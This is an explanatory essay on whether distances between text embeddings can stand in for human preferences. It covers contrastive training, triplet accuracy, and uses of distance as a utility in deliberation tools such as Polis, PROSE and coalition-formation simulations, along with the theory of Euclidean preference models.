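# Does the distance between text embeddings track human preference?

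## What does it mean to read the distance between texts as a preference?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model, the encoder, assigns to a piece of writing. The list has the same length for every text, so each text becomes a point in one common space and a computer can measure the distance between any two. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 150 such models released in recent years. Programs use these models to find passages relevant to a query, detect duplicates and sort documents by theme.

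Some models of group decision-making also use the distance between texts to estimate what people prefer. On the online deliberation platforms Polis and Remesh, participants write statements and vote on some of the statements others have written. Suppose the embedding of what a participant wrote represents that person, and they like a statement less the farther its embedding is from theirs. Distances could then help predict the votes they didn't cast, group participants with similar preferences, and find a statement that suits a whole group. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) argue that ordinary embeddings don't support treating distance as a measure of preference, because developers train and test them for other purposes.

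### How an encoder learns where to put a text

Most encoders begin as language models with a long training on ordinary text behind them. Such a model turns each word of the input into a vector (a list of numbers), and a pooling step merges the word vectors into a single one. The decisive stage comes afterwards, and nearly all current encoders go through it: contrastive learning. A training example consists of a text x, a "positive" text y⁺ that is related to it, and several "negatives" y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on that are not. The training program embeds them all and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model has done badly. In the standard version, known as InfoNCE, the loss is

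−log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is a similarity score, normally the cosine defined below, and the temperature τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss. When the positive scores far above every negative, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. After each batch, the program adjusts the model slightly to lower the loss, which moves related texts together and unrelated ones apart.

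What the distance measures then depends on which texts count as related. Zhang and colleagues list several common sources of positive pairs, including questions with their answers, the titles of web pages with the text below them, and social-media posts with their comments. These texts are paired whether or not they agree, so a furious comment counts as related to its post just as an admiring one does.

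Some of the training does use contradiction. *Sentence-T5* (2021), which introduced the family of encoders that Blair and colleagues use most, describes two stages. The first uses two billion question-answer pairs from community websites, and the second uses 275,000 examples that human annotators had labelled for logical inference. For each sentence in the second stage, the positive is a sentence that follows from it and the negative is one that contradicts it. Encoders are still trained in contrastive stages. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) has three: broad pretraining, then retrieval with "hard negatives" (wrong texts that a search ranks fairly high), then a mixture of retrieval, classification, clustering and similarity tasks.

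The usual tests reward the same things. MTEB, the main benchmark, has 56 English datasets for tasks of these kinds, and an extension of it has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. In the similarity tests, people score pairs of sentences, and an encoder does well if its cosines correlate with their scores. Annotators for *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), a widely used similarity test, scored pairs from 0 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (the same meaning). *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) reprints their scoring guide, which uses "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" as its example of a 2. The birds fly in opposite directions, but the sentences share some details, so the pair scores higher than the 1 given to sentences that share only a topic. An encoder that matched these annotators perfectly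 would therefore rate such a pair as partly similar despite the reversal.

### Cosine and straight-line distance

The cosine similarity of two embeddings x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance, ‖x − y‖, is the straight-line distance between the two points. These measures can disagree about which of two points is closer to a third. The point (3, 0) lies in the same direction as (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible. But (0.8, 0.6) is closer to (1, 0) in a straight line, at a distance of 0.63 rather than 2.

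They cannot disagree once every vector has length one. Expanding the square gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩ = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

When embeddings have length 1, the distance between them falls as their cosine rises, so the text with the highest cosine is always the closest. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives a short proof. This condition is common in practice. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1 by default, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*, and Blair and colleagues assume the same of theirs.

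Bouhsine was replying to Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, who had shown that in certain recommendation models one can stretch the embeddings in a way that changes their cosines without changing the model's predictions. Bouhsine accepts the result, blames training that leaves the length of the vectors free, and advises, "do not compute distances in a geometry you did not train for." This advice also applies to reading distance as preference. Fixing the length settles which measure of closeness to use, but it does not turn a geometry trained on relatedness into one trained on approval.

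### A reversed text that scores higher

In the opening example in Blair and colleagues, a person wrote "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics," and gave true freedom as the reason. This text is the anchor, which represents the person's position in the embedding space. The example compares it with two other texts. One repeats the anchor almost word for word, but with "illegal" for "legal" and "a place" for "no place". The other reads: "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence." The encoder, a large Sentence-T5 model, gives the reversed text a cosine of 0.87 with the anchor and the reworded text 0.82. By the formula above, the distances are 0.51 and 0.60. If a smaller distance meant a stronger preference, this person would prefer the text that contradicts their opinion to the one that paraphrases it.

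Blair and colleagues describe the trouble as a mismatch between semantic and preferential similarity. Semantic similarity is closeness in topic, wording and meaning. Two texts are preferentially similar if a person who holds one would endorse the other, which depends on stance (the position a text takes for or against something) and the values behind it. The reversed text takes the opposite stance to the anchor, but this encoder ranks it closer to the anchor than the reworded text because it shares the anchor's topic, vocabulary and sentence structure. The reworded text defends secular law and never says that "it" should be legal, so a person could accept one and reject the other. The ranking is still wrong, because the writer of the anchor would plainly reject the reversed text.

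The main measure in this research is triplet accuracy, the share of triplets that the encoder ranks correctly. A triplet consists of an anchor a, a text p that the person prefers and a text n that they like less. The encoder ranks the triplet correctly if the margin s(a, p) − s(a, n) is positive. For the same three texts, the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05, so the triplet counts as an error. Random guessing would score 50%.

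In the example, we know which text is preferred because someone wrote it to agree with the anchor. With real participants, we use their votes or ratings. In one of the surveys that Blair and colleagues use, 100 people each rated five statements on abortion. Five statements make ten pairs, so there were 1,000 possible triplets, of which 846 remained after ties were removed. On real data of this kind, four widely used encoders average between 58% and 65%. The measure counts a margin of −0.05 as the same error as a margin of −0.50. Each triplet compares two statements for one person, so the measure never compares how much different people like a statement.

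### From distance to choice

To predict choices from distances one needs a model of the person who chooses. Utility is a number that stands for how much someone likes an option. In an ideal-point model each person has a favourite position u in some space, and an option at position x has less utility the farther it lies from u. Blair and colleagues use the negative squared distance:

U(x) = −‖u − x‖²

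Utility is then 0 at the ideal point and negative everywhere else. Political scientists have long estimated such points for legislators from their recorded votes. The embedding approach instead gets the ideal point directly from the person's own text. The simplest version uses the whole embedding of the anchor as u. The model in Blair and colleagues measures distance only along the few directions of the space that carry stance and values on the topic.

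People do not choose with perfect consistency, so a further step converts utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. The chance that a person prefers p to n is

Pr(p over n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(p) − U(n)))

Equal utilities give a chance of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

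In the example, with the whole embedding as the ideal point, the utilities are −0.36 for the reworded text and −0.26 for the reversed one. Under the model, the writer of the anchor therefore has a 47.5% chance of preferring the text that shares their view, slightly below one half when it should be above. Multiplying every squared distance by 50 only changes the units and leaves every ranking the same, but it lowers that chance to below 1%. The ranking of the texts therefore does not determine how confident the prediction should be. The scale has to come from somewhere else, in practice from data on choices.

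The contrastive loss has the same form. With a single negative, the fraction inside it is the Bradley-Terry probability that y⁺ beats y⁻, with s/τ as the utility. So an encoder does learn from comparisons between texts, but the winner of each comparison is the related text, whether or not people prefer it.

### Three claims about one number

The statement that two texts are "close" can carry any of three claims, and an argument for one of them is easily mistaken for an argument for another:

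- Meaning: texts that lie close together mean similar things.
- Endorsement: texts that lie close together are ones that the same people endorse, so that a person prefers what lies nearer to their own words.
- Magnitude: the size of the distance measures how much a person likes a text.

The makers of encoders endorse the claim that distance tracks meaning. OpenAI tells developers that the distance between two vectors measures their "relatedness". Standard tests support this claim. *bge-large-en-v1.5*, an encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), averages 83 on the ten similarity datasets in MTEB, where 100 would be a perfect correlation with human scores.

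Text encoders scored lower on a different kind of test. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 volunteers two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more alike. When the items were single words, seven encoders agreed with the human choices between 57% and 69% of the time. This is weak evidence against the encoders, because the people hardly agreed with each other. On comparisons that exactly two people had judged, Cohen's kappa was 0.056, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The word pairs were random, and many of the questions probably had no good answer.

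The legal/illegal example shows that the claim about endorsement does not follow from the claim about meaning. Only evidence about what people approve of can support the claim about endorsement. Treating relatedness as liking often does little harm. OpenAI lists recommendation among the uses of its embeddings, and a reader who enjoyed one article on gardening may well enjoy another. In a deliberation, however, all the statements are already on the topic, and stance accounts for much of why a participant accepts one and rejects another.

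Ranking texts correctly cannot establish that the size of the distances matches the strength of a person's preferences. Distance, squared distance and one minus the cosine all put the example's texts in the same order, but the reworded text is 18% farther from the anchor than the reversed one by distance, and 38% farther by either of the other two. The ranking doesn't show which figure describes the person's feelings.

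The raw scores are also a poor guide to strength. BAAI reports that its encoder's cosines fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't mean that two sentences are similar. The documentation of *e5-large*, another common encoder, gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.0. Both sources attribute the narrow range to a training temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies a text's weight in the loss formula by e⁵, or about 148, so spreading the scores wider would do little to reduce the loss. Both sources advise users to rely on the order of the scores, not their absolute values.

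Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation concerns rankings within each participant, not whether distances are calibrated. They also compare similarity with ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, pooled across participants, but they use rank correlation, which measures only order. Order is enough to guess which of two statements a person would prefer. A procedure that picks the statement with the smallest total distance to all participants also needs calibrated distances, because it treats a distance of 0.60 as the same amount of dissatisfaction for every participant.

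## Which systems treat embedding distance as an agent's utility?

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulate a community that has to agree on a text, such as its constitution. Each simulated member, or agent, has an ideal text and votes on proposals according to their embedding distance from that text. Other researchers use embeddings to check whether a set of questions represents the people who asked them, to locate common ground, or to find people with similar views. Blair and colleagues consider work of this kind to depend on distance matching preference. Some systems only need distance to rank texts correctly for each person, while others need a closer match because they compare one person's distances with another's.

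### How a coalition forms around a text

The model starts from a status quo, a text r that stays in force unless enough agents support an alternative. Each agent v has an ideal point pᵥ and begins as a coalition of one. A program called the mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise p to their members. Those who accept leave to form a new coalition around p. The process stops when one coalition contains half of the agents. Briman and colleagues took the framework from Edith Elkind and others, who had not specified how to generate the compromises.

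In the simplest version, an agent accepts p if

d(pᵥ, p) < d(pᵥ, r)

that is, if the proposal lies closer to their ideal than the status quo does. An optional rule called coalition discipline lets members leave only if enough of their coalition votes yes.

The probabilistic version makes agents more flexible. They still accept anything at least as close as the status quo, but they may also accept a proposal that lies farther away, with probability

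(2 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−d(pᵥ, p)² / (2σ²))

Briman and colleagues describe σ as a measure of altruism, with larger values making an agent more accommodating. But their formula sets the acceptance probability by the height of a bell curve, and a larger σ makes the curve wider and its peak lower, so at short distances it makes an agent less likely to accept. At a distance of 0.8, an agent with σ = 1 accepts 58% of the time and an agent with σ = 1.5 accepts 46% of the time. The agent with σ = 1.5 accepts more often only beyond a distance of about 1.2. The text simulations use σ values of 0, 1 and 1.5.

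The probabilistic version also relies more on the encoder, because an agent's chance of voting yes depends on the size of the distance. Under the simple rule, the vote depends only on which of two texts is closer, so the distances only need to rank the texts correctly.

The mediator's target compromise is the average of the two coalitions' points, weighted by their size. If three agents have gathered at p₁ and one remains at p₂, the target is ¾p₁ + ¼p₂. This average minimises the weighted sum of *squared* distances, but Briman and colleagues define the compromise as the point with the smallest weighted sum of plain distances and incorrectly state that the two are the same in Euclidean space. With plain distances, moving one unit from p₁ towards p₂ adds three units to the three agents' combined distance and subtracts only one from the fourth agent's, so the best point is p₁ and the larger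 coalition concedes nothing. Whether the model recommends a compromise at all therefore depends on whether dissatisfaction grows with distance or with its square, which cannot be determined from any ranking of texts.

### Sentences about global warming

In the text simulations, each ideal is a sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote all of them when asked for as many different sentences as there were agents. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder turned each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers.

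Averaging two sentence embeddings gives a vector but no text, so the mediator searches for a sentence. GPT-3.5 writes ten combinations of the two coalitions' sentences, the program embeds them, and the mediator proposes the one whose embedding is closest to the weighted average.

The simulations use the straight-line distance for vectors of length 1, √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between two embeddings. Briman and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that this equals √2 sin(θ/2). Since 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2), the distance is actually 2 sin(θ/2). The printed formula would put opposite vectors 1.41 apart instead of 2, the maximum given in the same footnote. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't change any ranking, so the error doesn't affect the simple voting rule. If the code used the printed formula, however, the error would change every probability of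 accepting a text worse than the status quo under the probabilistic rule.

Briman and colleagues compared five mediators by the average number of rounds before a large enough coalition formed:

| Mediator | Mean rounds |
|---|---|
| Best of ten sentences, first prompt | 4.8 |
| Best of ten sentences, second prompt | 5.1 |
| Best of ten sentences, third prompt | 5.5 |
| A single combined sentence | 7.5 |
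| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Each round merges at most two coalitions, so if all agents start alone, bringing half of them together takes at least four rounds with ten agents and nine with twenty. The averages therefore almost certainly come from runs with ten agents, the smallest number in the study, and the best mediator came close to the four-round minimum.

### What the simulation can show

Briman and colleagues state their main assumption in Remark 10: "We assume that Euclidean distance in the embedding space reflects agent preferences." They acknowledge that "it may not hold uniformly across domains."

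The simulation cannot test this assumption, because it uses distance at every stage. The agents vote by distance, and the mediator selects sentences by distance. Briman and colleagues count rounds, but they also judge the final text by its average distance from the ideals of the agents who back it. A sentence that lies between two ideals will tend to win votes in the simulation whether or not a person who held either view would accept it. The results do establish that GPT-3.5 can write sentences that this encoder places between two others, and that the best of ten attempts gets closer than a single one. An encoder that placed sentences purely by their vocabulary might well produce the same pattern if the combined sentences reused words from both originals.

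The choice of topic also makes the task easier. Every ideal is a suggestion for dealing with global warming, and the prompt did not ask for anyone who opposes doing so. One agent might want a carbon tax and another more forests, but there is little reason to expect one agent's ideal to be another's sentence with the meaning reversed, so the failure in the legal/illegal example would seldom arise here. Briman and colleagues leave studies with people, and trials in communities such as Wikipedia, to future work.

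### Which questions should the experts answer?

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public discusses a policy in small groups, and the groups propose questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only a few, which a moderator usually picks. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff et al., 2025) measures how well such a selection represents the participants. It sets each participant's utility for a question equal to the cosine similarity between that question's embedding and the embedding of the participant's own question. A participant's utility for a slate (the list of questions put to the panel) is their highest utility for any question on it.

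Their test comes from the theory of voting and goes by the name of justified representation. If there are n participants and k questions, a group of n/k people with similar interests is large enough to deserve one question. A slate W fails the test if there is a group S of at least that size, and a proposed question q, such that

minᵢ uᵢ(q) > maxᵢ vᵢ(W), with i running over the members of S

Here uᵢ(q) is person i's utility for q, and vᵢ(W) is their utility for the slate W. Every group member's utility for q must be higher than any member's utility for the slate. De and colleagues divide the size of the largest such group by n/k. Lower is better, and the slate passes if the result is below 1.

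In 12 past sessions, on American electoral reform and on AI chatbots and agents, half of the moderators' slates failed the test. The worst slate had a value of 2.23. Out of 293 proposed questions, each standing for one participant, about 60 formed a group with a shared complaint, when 27 would have been enough to deserve a question. An optimisation program that chose slates to minimise the value reduced it to between 0.24 and 0.53. All of these figures depend on the assumption that the cosines are people's real utilities.

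The test compares one person's cosines with another's, so its result depends on more than each person's own ranking. Suppose one member of a two-person group worded their question so unusually that it has a low cosine with everything. The slate scores 0.35 and the alternative 0.50 for this person, while the scores for the other person are 0.65 and 0.80. Both prefer the alternative by the same margin, but the test finds no violation because the alternative's lowest score, 0.50, is below the slate's highest, 0.65. Applying the same increasing function to every cosine would not change any result, but raising or lowering one person's scores alone could. The encoder therefore has to order pairs of texts correctly across the whole group.

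De and colleagues checked their utilities on the Quora Question Pairs dataset, in which people marked whether two questions mean the same thing. With each of three encoders, a random pair of duplicates had a higher cosine similarity than a random pair of non-duplicates about 87% of the time. This supports the claim that distance tracks meaning. Inferring preference from meaning requires a weaker assumption for questions than for opinions. Someone who asked how ranked-choice voting has worked elsewhere should be content if another participant asks the same question in other words, since the experts would give the same answer.

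The check tells us much less about questions that differ in meaning, which are involved in most of the audit's comparisons. We can't tell from the Quora labels whether someone who proposed a question about the cost of new voting machines would, if nobody asks it, rather hear about voter education or gerrymandering. De and colleagues also found that slates optimised with one encoder scored well with the others, but encoders with similar training could easily share errors. They note that they had no way to ask the participants of past events, and suggest doing so during live ones. They use cosines for practical reasons, since an organiser knows very little about each participant and a moderator can explain the method to participants.

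### Approval as a stretch of a line

Before the work on preferential similarity, its first author, Carter Blair, proposed a model that doesn't use amounts of utility. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that embedding a set of statements and then reducing the number of dimensions yields a single line of opinion. In its example, the line runs from unhindered AI development to a permanent ban on advanced systems. Each voter approves every statement within one interval on the line and rejects every statement outside it.

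If k of n voters approve a statement, it scores 2k − n, which is approvals minus rejections. The procedure adds up the scores of neighbouring statements and selects the stretch of line with the highest total. Areas with many submitted statements therefore count for more, which is how the model reflects what the debate is about. Suppose 100 voters give three neighbouring statements 70, 40 and 65 approvals, for scores of +40, −20 and +30. The three together total 50, more than the 40 of the first alone, so the region of consensus includes a statement that most voters reject.

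This calculation uses only the order of the statements on the line and the two points where each voter's approval begins and ends. Stretching or compressing any part of the line would not change the result. But the order has to be right, because in this model a voter who approves two statements must also approve everything between them.

Blair, Armstrong and colleagues use this property to search for the two ends of the interval by repeated halving. Their program needs little more than 30 answers from each voter, rather than an answer for each of 100,000 statements. If the voter rejects a statement to the left of one they approve, the program assumes they also reject everything farther left. If the encoder put even one reversed statement next to the one it contradicts, as in the legal/illegal example, a voter's honest rejection could make the program wrongly rule out a whole run of statements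 that they approve.

The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because they use no text, only 100 artificial voters with random intervals on a line that is correct by construction. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues suggest using data from platforms such as Polis as a next step.

### Distances that only suggest groups

Embeddings have a smaller role in *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025). Its program, PROSE, summarises a group's opinions as a list of statements within a word limit, and longer statements need more supporters. One test case is a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with 41 participants and a limit of 164 words. That makes four words per person, so a 40-word statement needs ten supporters.

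To find ten likely supporters, PROSE can pick one participant and select the people whose embedded comments lie closest. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads what the ten wrote and drafts a statement for them. GPT-4o then estimates each person's agreement with the draft separately, without using embedding distance. If the embedding has grouped people who disagree, the draft will probably win too little support, and PROSE will choose another.

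PROSE therefore only needs the distance to give a usable grouping some of the time. Bad groups waste attempts, and a good statement may never get written if its natural supporters lie far apart, but PROSE doesn't count a wrong distance as anyone's approval. It can also find groups by estimating how far each participant agrees with 50 short statements and looking for neighbours among these lists of ratings instead.

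Boehmer and colleagues also tested a simpler method that relies on the embeddings alone. It sorts participants into clusters by their embeddings and writes one statement for each cluster, with no further checks. On the Bowling Green data, the statements assigned to participants received an average rating of 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.54 for PROSE. On three sets of drug reviews, the gap was between 0.28 and 0.59. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because PROSE also tries out many more statements. A language model supplied the ratings, not the participants. Boehmer and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for these ratings because they thought reusing the one PROSE uses to choose statements would favour PROSE. The coalition simulations, by contrast, use the same score to make choices and to judge them.

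### Polis builds its map from votes

Polis also represents opinion as a space, and it builds its map of participants from their votes (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). The map can look much like a plot of text embeddings, but the wording of the comments has no influence on it.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes how Polis maps and groups its participants. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. Nobody votes on every comment, so Polis fills each blank with the average vote for that comment. If 70% of voters approved it, with approval counting as 1 and disapproval as 0, the blank becomes 0.7. Each row is then a point in a space with one dimension per comment. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the plane that minimises the sum of squared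 distances between the points and their projections onto it, and these projections form the two-dimensional map. Another standard method, k-means, then divides the participants into groups so that they lie close to the centre of their own group. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), the groups help identify the comments that best distinguish one group from another.

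In such a table, "it should be legal" and "it should be illegal" are two separate columns. People who approve the first and reject the second end up far from those who do the reverse, no matter how many words the two comments share. Distance between participants reflects differences in what they approve because approval is the only input. Unlike an encoder, which can place a new text immediately, Polis cannot place a comment until people vote on it.

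Grossi still criticises each step. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. K-means can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Filling blanks with averages is crude and, unless the software corrects for it, pulls people who have cast few votes towards the middle of the map. Grossi's deeper objection to filling blanks is a democratic one, that it attributes to participants attitudes they never expressed. This objection would hold even if the predictions were more accurate, and it applies equally to votes inferred from the distance between two texts.

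## What must be true for a distance to serve as a utility?

Briman and colleagues state the link between distance and preference in one sentence, Remark 10. The ideal-point formula, U(x) = −‖u − x‖², where u is the embedding of the person's own text, requires six assumptions, any one of which can fail while the other five hold.

### Six assumptions

A person's text must state their ideal point. Suppose a participant in a debate on the minimum wage wants $20 an hour but writes "Raise it to $15" because she thinks the council will pass nothing higher. The model places her ideal point at $15 and predicts that she prefers a proposal of $14 to one of $18, when she actually prefers $18.

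Utility must depend only on how far a text lies from a person's ideal point, not on the direction. But someone who wants a $2 bus fare may mind a $3 fare far more than a $1 fare, even though both are a dollar away.

The same encoder must place people and texts in one space. A woman who writes about her brother's trouble paying for insulin may want a cap on drug prices most of all, but an encoder could easily put her closer to other stories of illness than to a proposal for that cap. A shared space also puts everyone at distance zero from their own text, which implies that nobody prefers another participant's statement to their own. Yet people in discussions often find that someone else has put their view better than they did.

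Everyone must weigh the dimensions alike. Suppose a text's first coordinate is its position on taxes and its second is its position on schools, and two people both have their ideal at (0, 0). Text A lies at (1, 3) and text B at (2, 1). The squared distances are 10 and 5, so both should prefer B. But if one of them weighs taxes nine times as heavily as schools, that person's weighted squared distances are 9 + 9 = 18 for A and 36 + 1 = 37 for B, and they prefer A.

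Distance can serve as a utility only if no text has an advantage that appeals to everyone, whatever their position. Political scientists call such an advantage valence. Two statements can take exactly the same position even though one is plainly worded and the other is garbled and includes a wrong figure. If distance measures only position, the model predicts that everyone is indifferent between them, but nearly everyone would choose the first.

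Finally, preferences on one issue must not depend on what happens on another. Economists call this separability. Consider someone who wants either a carbon tax or a cap on emissions, but not both. Let t be 1 if a proposal includes the tax and 0 if it doesn't, let c do the same for the cap, and let the person's ideal be (a, b). The model's gain in utility from adding the tax is

−(1 − a)² + a² = 2a − 1

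The cap doesn't appear in this expression because its part of the distance cancels. Under the model, the tax is therefore equally desirable with or without the cap, but this person wants the tax only if there is no cap.

### From ranks to amounts, and from one person to another

If the distances rank the texts correctly for every person, they are an ordinal utility. Only their order carries information, so any increasing function of them would work equally well.

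With cardinal utility, the sizes of differences in utility also matter. Suppose three texts lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 from a person. If utility is the negative of distance, moving from the first text to the second lowers utility more than moving from the second to the third (0.3 against 0.2). If utility is the negative of squared distance, the first move lowers it less than the second (0.21 against 0.24).

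A ranking can't show whether utility is minus the distance or minus the squared distance, but choices under risk could. The person could choose between getting the middle text for certain and a lottery that yields the best text with probability p and the worst otherwise. They are indifferent at p = 0.40 if utility is minus the distance, and at p = 0.53 if it is minus the squared distance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a cardinal utility scale, fixed except for its zero and unit. An easier method is to use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the size of a difference from how reliably someone picks one option over the other, but this works only if people's inconsistency follows the logistic curve.

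Adding up gains and losses across people also requires a common unit. Suppose Ana prefers text x to text y by 0.3 and Ben prefers y to x by 0.2. The total is higher for x. If we double all of Ben's utilities, he makes the same choices as before, even among lotteries, but the total is now higher for y. We could get a common unit from the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that everyone chooses with the same amount of noise, but then a participant who votes erratically because they are tired is counted as someone who hardly cares.

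To say which of two people is worse off, one also needs a common zero. Blair and colleagues expand the squared distance in a way that makes the difficulty visible:

U(x) = 2⟨u, x⟩ − ‖u‖² − ‖x‖²

The term ‖u‖² is the same for every text, so it cancels whenever one person compares two texts. Replacing it with any number, even a different one for each person, would not change anyone's choices. But it does affect tests that compare utility levels between participants, such as the one De and colleagues apply to slates of questions.

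### Which rankings can distances produce?

A set of rankings is d-Euclidean if one can place every person and text in d-dimensional space so that each person prefers the nearer of any two texts. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this as the unfolding model. As *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one* (2010) explains, once the texts' positions are fixed, some rankings are inadmissible, meaning that no position for a person (an "ideal point") produces them.

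One dimension and three texts are enough to show it. Let three proposals set the bus fare at nothing, $1 and $3. The midpoints between them lie at $0.50, $1.50 and $2, and a person's ranking changes only when their ideal fare crosses a midpoint:

| Ideal fare | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.50 | Free | $1 | $3 |
| $0.50 to $1.50 | $1 | Free | $3 |
| $1.50 to $2 | $1 | $3 | Free |
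| Above $2 | $3 | $1 | Free |

Three texts can be ranked in six ways, but distance along a line can produce only four of them. The missing two put the $1 fare, the middle option, last. A rider could reasonably rank it last if they want free buses but think that a city that charges at all should charge enough to cover the cost of collecting the money. Any three fares would have the same problem, because the middle of three points on a line is never the farthest from any point.

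With A texts on a line there are A(A − 1)/2 pairs, each with one midpoint, so there are at most 1 + A(A − 1)/2 rankings, as Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004), in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, note. If the texts are equally spaced, many midpoints coincide and only 2A − 2 rankings remain. In a plane, a line takes the place of each midpoint: the perpendicular bisector of the two texts, with the people who prefer one text on one side and those who prefer the other across from them. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ*, give the maximum number of regions between such boundaries, from a theorem that I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman proved in 1977. For ten texts, their formulas give:

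| Dimensions | Rankings available, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 916 |
| 3 | 10,366 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 (all of them) |

Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, found how many dimensions are always enough. For I people and A texts, with ties allowed, the smallest number of dimensions that can represent every possible set of rankings is

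min(I, A − 1)

Each half of the formula comes from a geometric construction. For A − 1, the texts sit at the corners of a figure whose sides are all equal, such as a triangle for three texts or a tetrahedron for four. The triangle's bisectors meet at its centre and cut the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. For I, each person has their own axis, and a text's coordinate on that axis records how highly the person ranks it. The person sits at a large distance t along the axis. Their squared distance from a text x is ‖x‖² − 2txᵢ + t², where xᵢ is the text's coordinate on their axis. When t is large enough, the middle term decides the order, so the person's favourite is the nearest text. This construction puts people far from every text, where no statement they could write would place them.

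If nobody is ever indifferent between two texts, one dimension fewer is sometimes enough. For three people, for example, the general formula gives three dimensions, but *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022) shows that a plane can represent any strict rankings they have of up to seven texts. With eight texts, some sets of rankings need the third dimension.

The known guarantee is the same for some other measures of distance. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove that min(I, A − 1) dimensions also suffice for every p-norm, including city-block distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences along each axis.

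### What happens with too few dimensions

If three people rank three texts ABC, BCA and CAB, distances on a line cannot represent all three rankings. The middle text on a line is never the farthest from anyone, but each of these texts comes last for somebody. The same pattern with k people and k texts, where each person's ranking is the previous one with its first text moved to the end, needs at least k − 1 dimensions.

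*Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2023) uses this pattern to study how often distances fail to match people's rankings, and by how much. It gives a lower bound on the chance that a set of random rankings contains the pattern. By its formula, if 20 people rank three texts at random, there is at least a 92% chance that no placement of the people and texts on a line gives distances that match all the rankings. When the number of dimensions is small compared with the numbers of people and texts, nearly all random sets of rankings have no such placement.

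A set of rankings can fail to fit a Euclidean model because of one misplaced pair, so they also measured the size of the error. They started from an arbitrary collection of distinct rankings and assumed the best possible Euclidean model of them. They then drew a new person's ranking at random from all A! possibilities. The error is the number of pairs of texts on which this ranking disagrees with the closest one the model can represent. Instead of computing the best model, for which no efficient general method is known, they used the cyclic pattern to put an upper limit on how many rankings any model can represent at once. They then chose that many rankings at random from all the possible ones and calculated how far a new ranking would be from the nearest.

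In some cases the expected error was at least 7% of all pairs. The error is largest when there are few dimensions relative to the number of texts, and the result applies only if the original collection contains at least as many different rankings as the space can hold. A more regular spread than a random one could leave smaller gaps, so the true minimum may be a little lower than this estimate. It may also be higher, because the estimate covers only one of the ways a set of rankings can fail. Real preferences are far from random, since people who agree on one statement tend to agree on others, and this should make them easier to represent.

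Thorburn and colleagues see a warning here for text embeddings, which have around a thousand dimensions to represent a language with some 100,000 words and vastly more sentences. The number of dimensions matters less within a single deliberation. In the session that De and colleagues found least representative, 293 participants had each proposed a question. Any set of rankings of those questions would fit in 292 dimensions, and even the fairly small encoder in Briman and colleagues' simulations has 512. A minimum error of 7% wouldn't explain much either, since ordinary encoders get roughly 35% to 42% of real triplets wrong. A shortage of dimensions could still matter if preference depends on only a few directions of the space, but the errors of the embedding as a whole must have another cause.

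### An encoder fixes the points in advance

The representation theorems let us choose every position after seeing the rankings, whereas an encoder fixes the position of every text before anyone votes.

Fixing the positions of the texts, but not the ideal point, rules out few rankings in a space with many dimensions. If three texts don't lie on one line, each ranking of them has a region of the plane where any ideal point produces that ranking. The same holds for A texts that don't fit into fewer than A − 1 dimensions. In any such space, some ideal point would give the right order for the legal/illegal example. It would only have to lie on the correct side of the boundary between the reworded text and the reversed one.

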